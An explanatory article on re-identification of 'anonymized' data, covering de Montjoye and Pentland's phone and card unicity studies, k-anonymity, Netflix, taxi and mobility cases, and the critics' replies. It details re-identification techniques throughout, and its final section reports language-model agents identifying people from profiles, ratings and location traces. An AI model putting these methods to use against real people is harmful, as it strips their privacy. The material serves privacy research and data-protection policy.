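# Alex "Sandy" Pentland's work on re-identification and the limits of anonymized data

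## What does it mean to anonymize data, and what was Pentland's part in this work?

Phones and bank cards generate records as they work, such as which mast a phone connected to and at what hour, or which shop took a payment and on what day. Researchers call such records metadata. Before sharing them, a company usually removes names and account numbers and then describes the data as anonymous. Re-identification means linking a record without a name to a known person. In a series of papers that began in 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and several co-authors measured how much someone needs to know to do this. They found that a handful of known places and times is enough to single out most of the people in a dataset of a million or more.

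De Montjoye's adviser was Alex "Sandy" Pentland, a computer scientist who studies human behaviour through phone and payment records. According to the MIT Media Lab's profile *Alex 'Sandy' Pentland*, he helped to create the Media Lab and belongs to its Human Dynamics group. He values these records because they show where people spent time and what they bought, rather than what they chose to tell others on Facebook. In *Reinventing Society in the Wake of Big Data*, Pentland (2012) called them "data breadcrumbs" and said scientists can use them to tell whether a person will repay a loan or is likely to get diabetes. He wanted people to share them for the public good, so that health authorities could track influenza from person to person and planners could design cities that use less energy. In the same talk he warned that the data could also support a state worse than anything in George Orwell,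 and he proposed a "New Deal on Data" that would give individuals the final say over records about them. His programme depends on people and companies sharing such data, so he had a direct interest in whether they could do so safely.

Pentland co-wrote the second study but not the first. The first, on mobile phone records, is by de Montjoye, César Hidalgo, Michel Verleysen and Vincent Blondel. Pentland's link to it is that de Montjoye was a graduate student in his group, as MIT News noted in *How hard is it to 'de-anonymize' cellphone data?* in 2013. The second, on credit card records, is by de Montjoye, Laura Radaelli, Vivek Singh (a former postdoctoral researcher in Pentland's group) and Pentland, and appeared in *Science* in January 2015. De Montjoye and Pentland alone wrote two replies to critics in the same journal, *Assessing data intrusion threats* (2015) and *Response to Comment on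 "Unique in the shopping mall"* (2016). Neither man saw the findings as a reason to withhold such data. "Sandy and I do really believe that this data has great potential," de Montjoye told MIT News for *Privacy challenges*, its article on the card study. In 2018 the two men, Blondel and 18 others published *On the privacy-conscientious use of mobile phone data*, a comment on how to use phone data responsibly.

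### What removing names leaves behind

De Montjoye and his co-authors call data *simply anonymized* when its holder has removed names, account numbers and other obvious identifiers but kept each person's records together under a random code. In the phone data, each handset had a randomly generated number, and in the card data, all purchases made with the same card shared one. The records under one code make up that person's *trace*. A *point* is a single known fact that places the person somewhere at some time, such as in a certain shop on a certain day.

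Researchers need the random code to link each person's purchases and study how people move through a city or how their spending changes from month to month. But the code also makes a single mistake more harmful, because anyone who works out which code belongs to a neighbour gets all of that neighbour's records, including ones they knew nothing about.

To find the right code, they need *outside information*, which is anything they know about the person from a source other than the dataset. It need not be secret. For the card data, MIT News gave the example of one receipt, one Instagram photo of coffee with friends and one tweet about buying a phone. A colleague or former spouse would know more than that without looking anything up.

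### Medical records and k-anonymity

The best-known early case dates from 1997 and concerns hospital visits. A Massachusetts state agency had given researchers, and sold to industry, the medical records, without names, of about 135,000 state employees and their relatives. Sweeney (2002) describes in *k-Anonymity* how she bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and looked up the governor, William Weld. Six voters had his date of birth, three of them were men, and of those men, only Weld lived in his postcode. She then checked the matching medical record against publicly known facts about him, according to Narayanan and Felten (2014) in *No silver bullet*.

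Barth-Jones (2012) re-examines the case critically in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, but still credits it with a profound effect on the federal privacy rule for health data. Weld's exposure was not unusual. Sweeney reported, from summaries of the 1990 census, that postcode, sex and date of birth together probably made 87% of the US population unique.

None of those three attributes names anyone. Each is a *quasi-identifier*, an attribute that may identify a person in combination with others because it also appears beside a name in some outside source. Sweeney proposed making the quasi-identifiers less precise, which is called *coarsening*, until no one's combination was unique. A table has *k-anonymity* if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs at least k times, so that each person shares theirs with at least k−1 others. Her example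 is a table of eleven patients with k = 2, which gives the year of birth instead of the full date and hides the last digit of the postcode. Someone who knows a patient's race, sex, year of birth and postcode will always find at least two rows that match.

That protects less than it seems to. In the same small table, two rows describe black women born in 1965 who live in the same area, and both women have hypertension. A neighbour who knows that one of them is in the table cannot tell which row is hers, but can still learn that she has hypertension.

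A second difficulty, which matters more for phone and card records, is that the method requires the data holder to know beforehand which attributes an outsider might have. Sweeney stated this as an assumption and accepted that a holder who guesses wrong will release data that are less anonymous than intended. The guess is feasible for a medical table, since birth dates and postcodes appear on public lists and diagnoses mostly do not.

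### Film ratings and taxi rides

That line disappears in records of everyday behaviour. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 unnamed subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that eight ratings and their dates could single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. They then compared the file with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb and found very strong matches for two of them. The private ratings of one of the two gave hints of his politics and religion.

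Their method scores every record by how well it fits what the attacker knows, giving obscure films more weight than blockbusters. It accepts the best record only if that record scores well ahead of the runner-up. This requirement mattered because Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so a record could fit well even if the target's own record had not been released. The two researchers tested this by deleting the target's record and running the search again. With high probability, the program then correctly reported no match.

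Any of these ratings could be a quasi-identifier, since any film may come up in a conversation at work, and subscribers differ in which films they would rather keep private. To be safe, Netflix would have had to treat every film as a quasi-identifier and match each subscriber with another who had the same tastes. But most subscribers had nobody in the file who was even roughly similar to them. Narayanan and Felten call such data high-dimensional, meaning that it holds so many facts about each person that every record is likely to be unique and far from its nearest neighbour. The average Netflix customer had 213 ratings, each with a date, which makes 426 dimensions. Coarsening the data enough to create matches would have removed the differences in taste that the contest was about.

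Taxi data showed the same weakness with places and times. In 2014, after the phone study but before the card study, New York City released the times, coordinates, fares and tips of about 173 million rides from the previous year. The city had scrambled the cab numbers with MD5, a function that turns any text into a string of 32 characters. MD5 is hard to reverse without knowing what the text looked like, but cab numbers follow three short patterns, so the software developer Vijay Pandurangan recovered all of them. Gawker's *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip* recounts how Anthony Tockar, a graduate student, then collected time-stamped press photographs of film stars getting in and out of cabs, read the cab numbers off the pictures and looked up where the rides had gone and what they had cost.

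Gawker repeated the exercise with more celebrities and remarked on how many had left no tip. It then added a correction, because the database showed a tip of zero for most passengers who paid in cash. Gawker had apparently identified the right rides, but it could not reliably infer from the data that those passengers hadn't tipped.

The taxi file had no code for passengers, so each photograph revealed only one ride. A phone or card dataset has a code for each person, so the same method would reveal that person's whole trace. In a news article that accompanied the card study, Bohannon (2015) called this method a correlation attack and described the study as a simulation of one.

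### Unicity

Stories like these prove that re-identification can happen, but they don't measure how exposed the people in a given dataset are or show whether coarsening the data has helped. De Montjoye and his co-authors tried to measure this exposure with unicity, the share of people whose trace is the only one that fits a given number of their points.

1. Choose a number of points, p. Take one person's trace and draw p points from it at random.
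2. Search the whole dataset for every trace that contains all of those points.
3. If the search finds only one trace, which must be the person's own, count the person as singled out.
4. Do the same for everyone, or for a representative sample of people, and take the share who were singled out.

Let S be the set of traces that the search in step 2 finds. A person is singled out when |S| = 1, and unicity at p points, written ε<sub>p</sub>, is the fraction of people who are singled out. The points represent outside information, but they come from the dataset itself. Bohannon notes that nobody on the card study's team went through real tweets or receipts.

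A small example with four shoppers shows how it works. On Monday, A and B go to the bakery, while C and D go to the grocer. On Tuesday, A, C and D go to the gym, and B goes to the cinema.

| Shopper | Monday point | Tuesday point | Chance that one random point singles them out | Do both points single them out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bakery (fits A, B) | gym (fits A, C, D) | 0 | yes |
| B | bakery (fits A, B) | cinema (fits B only) | 1/2 | yes |
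| C | grocer (fits C, D) | gym (fits A, C, D) | 0 | no |
| D | grocer (fits C, D) | gym (fits A, C, D) | 0 | no |

With one point, only B can be singled out, and only if the draw produces the cinema. The average over the four shoppers is (0 + 1/2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1/8, so unicity is 12.5%. With two points, the draw always produces the full trace. A and B each have a unique pair of visits, while C and D have the same pair, so two of the four shoppers are singled out and unicity is 50%.

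Nothing shopper A did was rare. Another shopper was at the bakery on Monday, and two others were at the gym on Tuesday, but only A did both. A few ordinary facts can therefore be enough to single someone out, and a data holder can't solve the problem by deleting the unusual entries. Deleting B's trip to the cinema, for example, would still leave A's trace unique.

Unicity requires an exact match, so a single wrong fact about A would make the search fail. The Netflix method was designed to tolerate such errors. Someone who knows both of C's visits has narrowed four traces to two, but under unicity this still counts as a failure. Narayanan and Shmatikov measured partial progress in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking a subscriber out of the Netflix file with no outside information takes about 19 bits. An attacker who had eight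 ratings, two of them wrong, needed only a fraction of one more bit.

C and D are safe from being singled out because each has a twin, which is how k-anonymity protects people. If every trace in a dataset had a twin, unicity would be zero however many points an outsider knew. Coarsening the data can produce twins. If the data holder replaces both "gym" and "cinema" with "leisure", A and B become identical and unicity drops to zero, but nobody can then use the data to study who goes to the gym. One such change is enough here because each person has only two visits, whereas in a real trace with dozens of visits, a twin has to match on every one.

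## How few facts single out one person in phone and credit card records?

### The phone study

The 2013 study covers 15 months of records from 1.5 million mobile phone users in a small European country. Each record gives the antenna a phone connected to and the hour it connected, so a point in this dataset shows only which antenna's area someone was in during that hour.

De Montjoye, Hidalgo, Verleysen and Blondel measured unicity on a representative sample of the traces. Four random points were enough to single out 95% of them, and no trace needed more than 11. According to MIT News, an outsider would need to know that the person was within a couple of hundred yards of a transmitter, sometime within a given hour, on four occasions in a year.

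The four researchers then coarsened the data, by merging hours into longer windows and neighbouring antennas into larger areas, and measured unicity again. They found that it falls very slowly, roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution. If either the place or the time becomes k times less precise, then approximately

ε<sub>new</sub> = ε<sub>old</sub> × k<sup>−1/10</sup>

If the data become ten times less precise, k = 10 and 10<sup>−1/10</sup> is about 0.79, so unicity drops by about a fifth, from 95% to 75%. Halving unicity would require a k of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. If the rule held that far, the data holder would have to replace each hour with a window of about six weeks.

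These calculations are rough because the exponent is rounded and comes from a fitted curve. MIT News reports that half of the people were still unique with windows of 15 hours, or areas of 15 neighbouring antennas. The rule gives 72% for either change alone and 55% for both together, so the reported half seems more likely to come from both changes.

Luis Bettencourt, who studies social systems at the Santa Fe Institute, told MIT News that the uniqueness of people's paths through a city is exactly what researchers hope to find in such data. Coarsening the data blurs those paths, and would also have blurred the differences in taste in the Netflix ratings.

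### The card study

De Montjoye, Radaelli, Singh and Pentland repeated the measurement on three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. They didn't name the country, but said it belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each record gives the shop, the day and the amount paid. It wasn't obvious that the result would carry over. A shop is a more precise location than the area around an antenna, but a day is much less precise than an hour, and a card leaves a record only when its owner buys something. De Montjoye told MIT News he could imagine reasons for either outcome.

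The credit card results were close to the phone results. The shop and day of two purchases were enough to single out more than 40% of cardholders, and four purchases were enough for 90%. Seven were enough for every trace the team tested. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015) report in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, a critique of the study, that the team calculated unicity from a sample of 10,000 users.

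The team also tested what happens if the outsider knows the price only roughly, for instance from a photograph of a meal. They sorted prices into bands, each running from about 50% below a middle value to 50% above it. One band covered $16 to $49, so a $20 purchase and a $40 purchase at the same shop on the same day counted as a match. Even with bands this wide, three purchases singled out 94% of people.

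Adding the price raised unicity by 22% on average. That average must include cases where unicity started lower because the outsider knew fewer purchases or the data were coarser. With four purchases at full precision, unicity was already 90% without the price, so it could rise by at most ten percentage points.

Identifying 90% of people in the study required eight facts, a date and a shop for each of four purchases. Identifying 94% required nine facts, a date, a shop and an approximate price for each of three purchases. Some accounts wrongly claim that just one date, one place and one price identify 90% of people. The confusion is understandable because press reports referred to "three pieces of extra information", and each piece contained three facts.

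### What coarsening did to the card data

The team coarsened the card data by grouping nearby shops into clusters, widening the time window from one day to as many as 15, and using broader price bands. Four purchases with approximate prices still singled out more than 70% of people with one-week windows and clusters of 150 shops. The share fell below 15% with 15-day windows and clusters of 350 shops.

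"Unique in the Shopping Mall" describes the decline as slow, which is generous, since the share of people singled out by four purchases drops from over 70% to under 15% when the windows and clusters roughly double in size. Taken alone, that result suggests that coarsening works, but ten purchases still singled out more than 80% of people in the same very coarse data. The paper's case against coarsening therefore depends mainly on whether an outsider could plausibly know ten of someone's purchases. A stranger with a few receipts probably couldn't, but a spouse or a close colleague might.

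The coarse data were also much less useful. Grouping 10,000 shops into clusters of 350 leaves about 29 areas, and dividing three months into 15-day windows leaves about six periods. An economist could still compare spending between areas, but a planner could hardly use the data to study how people move around a city.

### Why a few more points undo the coarsening

A simplified calculation shows why ten purchases can single out a person in coarse records when four can't. Suppose any one purchase fits one cardholder in 100, and fitting one purchase doesn't change the chance of fitting the next. Of 1.1 million people, about 11,000 will fit the first purchase by chance, and about 110 of those will also fit the second. If the data holder makes the records so coarse that each purchase fits one person in ten, about 110 people will still fit four purchases by chance, but almost certainly no one except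 the actual cardholder will fit all ten.

| Purchases known | Other people who fit, at 1 in 100 per purchase | Other people who fit, at 1 in 10 per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| 2 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 110 |
| 6 | practically none | 1 |
| 10 | practically none | 0.0001 |

When an outsider knows four of the target's purchases, the coarsened data still hides the target among 110 people. With ten purchases, only the target matches. Each new purchase leaves only a fraction of the remaining group, so an outsider can make up for this tenfold coarsening by learning twice as many purchases.

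Real crowds shrink more slowly than this, because people who live near each other use the same shops and many of them shop on Saturdays. Crowds still shrink quickly because the data are sparse. With 10,000 shops and about 90 days, there are some 900,000 combinations of shop and day, and each cardholder has purchases in only a tiny fraction of them. Hidalgo made the same argument about phone records, telling MIT News that when the number of possible combinations is huge, the chance that two people follow exactly the same path is "almost nil". He expected something similar of web browsing, though identifying someone there might take more points. The card study makes a similar prediction for public transport, where each trip combines one of many entrances with one of many exits.

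Drawing the points at random probably makes re-identification look harder than it has to be. Random points tend to fall where a person's records are most concentrated, and those points are on average less useful for telling people apart. An outsider who could choose which facts to collect would look for unusual ones.

### Women and high earners

Four purchases singled out 93% of women and 89% of men. By income, the shares were 93% for high earners, 91% for the middle group and 88% for low earners. In a statistical model, the odds of being singled out were 1.75 times as high for high earners as for low earners, and 1.21 times as high for women as for men.

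Odds are easy to misread when nearly everyone is affected. They compare the people who were singled out with those who were not, so 93% of high earners means odds of 93 to 7, or about 13, and 88% of low earners means odds of 88 to 12, or about 7. The second figure is little more than half the first, though the shares differ by only five percentage points. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019), a survey of the field, describes high earners as 1.7 times "more prone to unicity", which makes the gap sound much larger than it is. The shares who could not be singled out, 12% of low earners and 7% of high earners, are more informative.

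The authors looked for an explanation in how people divide their purchases among shops. They measured this with entropy, which is higher when purchases are spread more evenly across more shops. Eight purchases at a single supermarket have an entropy of zero, while eight purchases at eight different shops have an entropy of three bits. Of the variables they examined, entropy best distinguished women from men and the income groups from one another. This could explain the differences in unicity, since a person who goes to many shops has more unusual combinations of visits. But the authors did not do a full causal analysis, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

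### Phones in Shenzhen

Sánchez and colleagues asked for the card data to test the result, but the authors replied that they could not share it for contractual and privacy reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the study, and the best available check is to measure unicity in other datasets. De Montjoye did this again with two other colleagues in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021), which reports that four points single out 98% of people in a dataset of a million phone users.

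A separate team, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2015), obtained a lower figure in *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*. They analysed 34 days of call records from 4.57 million phone users in Shenzhen, China. Four points singled out nearly 75% of the users. With more points, the share levelled off near 80%.

"Unique in the Crowd" (2013) predicted that its result would hold in more crowded places. More people share each neighbourhood there, but operators also put up more antennas, which makes each location more precise. Shenzhen had the highest population density of any Chinese city, and Yin and colleagues concluded that its extra antennas might not fully make up for the extra people. But density can't be the whole explanation. Among the American cities they used for comparison, the denser ones tended to have a larger share of frequent callers who could be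 singled out by the two places they visited most, from 10% in Kansas City to 30% in San Francisco.

Phone habits probably matter as well. Only 37% of the Shenzhen users made or received at least one call a day on average, compared with 80% in the American data. Yin and colleagues suggest that some people had more than one number and that some numbers were hardly used. Light use may also be why the curve levelled off, since a trace with only two or three records has no further points for an outsider to learn. Among frequent callers, the three most visited places singled out 49% in Shenzhen and 50% in the United States.

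Coarsening worked better in Shenzhen than the European results would suggest, but it again protected people less when an outsider knew more points. When Yin and colleagues merged all the antennas within squares of 2.8 kilometres, the share of people singled out by four points fell from 75% to 40%, while the share singled out by eight fell only from 80% to 64%. They also measured how far the merging distorted estimates of travel between districts, which are standard in transport planning. Against an outsider with four or eight points, slight blurring lost more accuracy for each reduction in risk than further blurring did.

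### Hiding the map and the calendar

Besides coarsening its records, a data holder can try to hide which real places and dates they refer to. An outsider needs that information to look up a known point in the dataset. The publishers of YJMob100K, a set of movement records for 100,000 people in Japan, tried to hide it by replacing coordinates with positions on an unnamed grid and dates with day numbers from 0 to 74.

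Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, recovered both the city and the dates. They rotated and flipped the grid in every possible way, compared the density of records with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities and found a near-perfect match with Nagoya. To find the dates, they looked for days when people did not commute. One was a Tuesday, and the full pattern of days off matched only one sequence of holidays between 2015 and 2024. The Tuesday was 22 October 2019, a public holiday for the emperor's enthronement. The quietest day in the data then fell on 12 October, the date of Typhoon Hagibis.

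With the real locations and dates recovered, an outsider could match ordinary knowledge of someone's whereabouts to the dataset, and Mishra and colleagues found that a few observations were often enough to single a person out. The publishers' disguise had failed because it preserved the city's layout and weekly patterns of activity, which also make the data useful.

### Apps in 33 countries

Hidalgo guessed that other kinds of behaviour would also have high unicity. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* (Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2021) provides a large test, using data on which apps 3.5 million people in 33 countries used over 12 months. Each data point records only that someone used a certain app at some time in the year, without a place, date or duration. Four apps drawn at random from a person's phone singled out 21.8% of people, far below the figures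 for phone locations and card payments.

The four least popular apps on each phone singled out 91.2% of people. This result differs from the random draw because a few apps have millions of users, while most have only a handful. An outsider learns almost nothing from knowing that someone uses a popular messaging service, but a club's membership app may narrow the search to a few hundred people. Sekara and colleagues call both tests unrealistic. They treat the random draw as a baseline and the rarest apps as an upper bound, so their abstract's statement that "four apps are enough" to re-identify 91.2% of people applies only to the upper bound.

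The share also varied by country and season. In samples of 20,000 people from the same country, based on one month of use, five random apps singled out 66.5% of Americans and 41.2% of Finns. The best predictor of a country's share was how unevenly users were spread across its apps. Where a few apps dominate and the rest have very few users, a randomly chosen app is more likely to be rare. In every country, people who used apps that few others did were easier to single out. In the pooled data, the share rose from June to August, when many people installed apps for travel and sport.

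## Does being unique in a dataset mean that a person can be identified?

Finding a single matching trace is not enough to identify a person. An outsider must first learn some of the person's data points, then rule out that the trace belongs to someone else. Critics of the credit card study objected that it assumed an outsider could do both.

### Names, receipts and cash

The main objections appeared in *Science* in April 2015, ten weeks after the study. In *Assessing data intrusion threats*, Barth-Jones, El Emam and colleagues (2015) agreed that data holders must balance privacy against usefulness, but thought the study assumed an unrealistically well-informed intruder. They feared that policymakers would abandon modern methods of protecting data because of the study. Some readers did lose faith in them. On the same page, in *A new privacy debate*, Meyer and Gotz (2015) took the study as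 further proof that true anonymization is "virtually impossible".

Barth-Jones and his co-authors pointed out that nobody had linked a card record to a person, although the study referred to reidentifying people. De Montjoye and Pentland answered with the example of a bank that gives a retailer the records of its 1.1 million customers, without names, for analysis. The retailer already has names and purchases from its loyalty scheme, so it could match those purchases to the bank's records and find out what the same people bought everywhere else. De Montjoye and Pentland called the example real, but they named no bank and reported no match, so it did not refute the critics' factual point.

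The critics also said the study had not shown how reliably an intruder could learn about someone's purchases. Luk Arbuckle, a privacy researcher at a Canadian children's hospital, made the same complaint in INFORMS's *Let's be reasonable about data privacy* (2015), saying he could barely remember his own shopping from last week, let alone someone else's from three months ago. De Montjoye and Pentland listed possible sources of this information, including receipts, branded shopping bags, public check-ins at restaurants, retailers' databases and the location records of phone apps. A neighbour with a few receipts can look up one person, while a retailer could match thousands of customers at once. Neither side estimated how many purchases a typical intruder could learn about.

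De Montjoye and Pentland also accused the critics of counting an intrusion as a breach only if it exposes every targeted customer. The critics' letter used the phrase "all targeted consumers" to describe what the study assumed an intruder could do, not to define a breach.

The critics' last complaint was that the data overstated the risk by leaving out cash and other banks' cards. De Montjoye and Pentland replied that an intruder would just need a few more points. A rough calculation suggests about ten purchases instead of four. Suppose, as in the simplified example above, that any one purchase fits one cardholder in 100, and that the target uses this card for half of all purchases. An outsider who sees ten purchases can expect five of them to be in the data, but doesn't know which five. Among 1.1 million cardholders, about 0.03 other people would fit at least five of the ten by chance, compared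 with 0.01 who would fit four purchases known to be on the card. The outsider would also need a search that tolerates misses, as the Netflix method did, so identifying the target would be a real challenge for a stranger, though less so for a spouse.

Later work by Arnaud Tournier and de Montjoye makes exact points less important. In *Expanding the attack surface*, they matched people using profiles of their habits, which stay recognisable over time. The method picked the right person out of 500,000 in a location dataset 79% of the time, according to Imperial College London's *New paper "Expanding the attack surface"*, and its accuracy fell by only about 1% a week as the profile aged.

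### Who is missing from the data

The sampling objection is harder to answer. The card data covered one bank's customers, and someone who is unique among them may not be unique nationwide.

Suppose that three people in a country share the same four points, and a dataset covering 2% of the population includes one of them. Each of the other two has a 98% chance of being absent from the data, so there is a 96% chance (0.98 × 0.98) that both are absent and the match looks unique.

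How sure an intruder can be of the match depends on whether they know that the target is in the data. Without that knowledge, the intruder has a one-in-three chance of being right, because the trace could belong to any of the three. If the intruder knows that the target is a customer of the bank, they can be certain, because the target's trace must be in the data and only one trace fits.

Barth-Jones and his co-authors assume an intruder who doesn't know whether the target is in the dataset, while de Montjoye and Pentland assume one who does. In de Montjoye and Pentland's example, a retailer has the records of all the bank's customers and may have seen the target pay with one of the bank's cards. They argued that assuming ignorance lowers the estimated risk without changing the actual risk. That goes too far, because an intruder who is ignorant will be wrong two times out of three. But a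 bank can't tell which kind of intruder will get its data, and it isn't difficult to find out where a colleague banks.

The sample's share of the population also matters. If 1.1 million people are 2% of the population, the country has 55 million inhabitants. In a country of 5 million, the same data would cover 22%, and the chance that both doubles are absent would drop to 61%. The card study never names the country, so outsiders can't work out how far its figures overstate uniqueness in the population.

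### Four million hospital records

Sánchez and colleagues repeated the sampling objection in their 2016 comment and added that the card study had tested anonymization badly. The study had coarsened shops, dates and prices separately, using bands fixed in advance. A fixed band may contain only one person, and coarsening each attribute separately can leave unique combinations. They called this method naive and said k-anonymity would have done better.

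To show this, Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2016) used the records of everyone discharged from hospitals in California in 2009, which avoids the sampling problem because no patient is missing. *Supplementary Materials for How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* describes the 3,985,166 records and their nine quasi-identifiers, which include age, postcode, hospital and length of stay. The state had masked the file before releasing it, by making rare values vaguer or blanking them out. To estimate the original risk, the researchers filled the gaps at random, in proportions the state had published. Almost 75% of the records in this reconstruction were unique, compared with 0.26% in the masked file.

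The 75% figure is probably too high because filling in each attribute separately creates combinations that few real patients have. The correlation between age and ethnicity fell from 0.36 to 0.21. The comparison between methods matters more, since the researchers applied both to the same reconstructed file.

Their k-anonymity program sorts the records by similarity, puts neighbouring records into groups of k and replaces each value with the range found in the group. With k = 2, no record remained unique, although an intruder could still guess between two. This method also lost less information than fixed bands that each covered an eighth of an attribute's range. Even fixed bands that each covered half the range, which would ruin the data for most purposes, left 51 records unique. To address the weakness in Sweeney's table, where both matching patients had hypertension, the researchers then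 added a rule called t-closeness, which requires sensitive values to be spread within each group much as they are in the whole file. Adding the rule lost only slightly more information.

### Would k-anonymity work on a long trace?

De Montjoye and Pentland replied that the hospital file "bears no resemblance to modern high-dimensional data sets", on which such methods fail. A simple calculation supports them. A twin must match on every value. If each value fits a share p of the population, and the values are independent, then a dataset of N people with d values each contains about N × p<sup>d</sup> chance twins for any one person. To expect at least one twin, the data holder needs

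p ≥ N<sup>−1/d</sup>

With 1.1 million people and nine values per person, every value must be vague enough to fit about 21% of people. With 200 values per person, each one must fit about 93% of people, which for a location is close to "somewhere in the country".

Real traces are easier to pair than this, because people have routines and colleagues keep similar hours. A good program would also pair people who resemble each other. But two neighbours who work in the same office still spend their weekends in different places, and wherever their traces differ, the program must widen an area or a time to cover both of them. Farzanehfar and colleagues cite a study of phone data by Gramaglia and Fiore, who measured privacy by k-anonymity and concluded that heavy coarsening improved it only slightly.

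Sánchez and his co-authors mention a weaker rule for linked records, called k<sup>m</sup>-anonymity, which requires every combination of up to m transactions to appear at least k times. With m = 4 and k = 2, unicity at four points would be zero by definition, but an outsider who knew a fifth purchase might still find the person. The researchers didn't test this rule in their comment, so the hospital results don't show how much useful detail it would preserve in card data.

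The hospital file also has no code that links one patient's admissions. Sánchez and his co-authors admit that adding one would raise the risk, and they call it "very rash" to release sensitive data with such a code. Without a code, an outsider who recognises one purchase learns at most its price, as in the taxi data, but researchers lose the links they need between purchases.

Arbuckle similarly distinguished masking, which removes names and account numbers, from proper de-identification, and wrote that nobody was known to have re-identified properly de-identified data. That claim is hard to test, because whenever someone re-identifies a dataset, critics can say that its holder hadn't de-identified it properly. The critics had also not yet shown that properly de-identifying long linked traces leaves any useful data.

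### Sixty million people

In 2015 El Emam, one of the letter's five authors, put a number on the sampling objection. He estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues reconstructed his method and found that it assumes everyone is either unique or has exactly one double. If α is the share of people who are unique in the population and f is the share of the population in the sample, the unicity in the sample will be

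ε<sub>sample</sub> = α + (1 − α)(1 − f)

because a person with one double looks unique whenever the double is absent. A sample can easily miss a single double, so this assumption gives the lowest population uniqueness that the sample allows. Farzanehfar and colleagues tried it on phone data. In a sample of 200,000 from a million people, two points singled out 86%. With f = 0.2, the formula gives α = 30%, but when they measured unicity in the full million, they found 69%.

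They then built a statistical model to estimate what would happen in a dataset the size of a large country. Its inputs were the antenna map, the hours at which people use their phones, the number of records per person and the way visits are divided among a person's usual places. The model predicts that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people, but this result is sensitive to the inputs. When they varied the inputs across 63 versions of the model, for 20 million people, the predicted share averaged 88% and was 43% at its lowest.

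They also calculated a lower bound that doesn't depend on this model. They proved that unicity falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line extending the decline measured near one million people must stay below the true curve. The line starts at 98% and drops by about 1.3 percentage points per additional million people, reaching 22% at 60 million. With five points, the lower bound at 60 million is 87%. The proof assumes that people move independently of one another, which is not quite true of families, and that the larger dataset covers the same area.

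For phone data, this is a good answer to the sampling objection. Anyone who is unique in a dataset that covers the whole country is also unique in the population. The answer doesn't automatically apply to card data, for which nobody has published a comparable estimate. Pentland did not co-write this study or the other later research described here, though de Montjoye co-wrote some of it.

### Partial matches and larger crowds

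A one-in-three guess may be good enough for a stalker or a tabloid, but unicity gives no credit for it. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, use a measure called correctness that does. Each person counts as 1 divided by the number of people who fit the same facts, and correctness is the average:

κ = (1/n) × Σ 1/|S<sub>i</sub>|

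Here n is the number of people and S<sub>i</sub> is the set of people who fit what the outsider knows about person i. In the example with four shoppers, A and B count as 1 each, and C and D as 1/2 each. Correctness is therefore 75%, whereas unicity was 50%.

The three researchers wanted to predict, from the results of a small test, how accuracy falls as the number of people grows. Their formula has two parameters. One is the entropy of the known facts, and the other describes how much of the population has rare combinations of facts, which keep some people identifiable even in a very large population. If a method is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000, the formula predicts 21% among 10,000, so high accuracy in a small test may not hold in a large population.

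They checked the formula against 476 sets of results. For methods that match a few points, as in the phone and card studies, its typical error was 3.6 percentage points when the test covered a tenth of the population, and 10.4 points when it covered a hundredth. They concede that they have no theoretical guarantee for such methods, because their derivation assumes one fixed set of facts per person.

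Methods differ greatly in how well they scale. The accuracy of identifying authors by their writing style drops quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates. For one face recognition system, the formula predicts 62% accuracy among all 7.5 billion people. That forecast extrapolates from a test on a million faces to a population about 7,500 times larger, far more than the researchers could check. They also warn that low average accuracy doesn't make a dataset safe, since some people are still identifiable when the average is 5%.

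### Language models as investigators

When Barth-Jones and his co-authors called the study's intruder unrealistic, gathering and matching outside information took skill and many hours. Language models that can search the web now do much of this work automatically. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave such a system edited profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News. It named 67% of them correctly, and 90% of the names it gave were right, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. These users had linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide. The researchers attribute the change to lower cost, since the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would.

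Matching a person to an anonymized record no longer requires a specially designed program. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Netflix data, using pools of 1,000 subscribers. Given two imprecise ratings and plain instructions, GPT-5 found the right subscriber 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older Netflix method. Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time, so the advantage depended on the model. With eight ratings, all three were right at least 97% of the time.

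Removing names from text offers limited protection against these systems. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people's public pages and tested 15 model set-ups on them. The best five identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models identified between 15% and 28% without searching the web, so some of the outside information was already in the models. Wen and Li then masked all names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose subjects models had identified. At least one model still identified 85% of them.

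Thees, Müller and Templ ran the test closest to the phone study in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026). They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of location data around each person's real home and, if they had one, workplace. Using only public sources, their system named 18 people correctly and one wrongly. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. In 2007, John Krumm named only about 5% of 172 drivers from GPS data, using a telephone directory.

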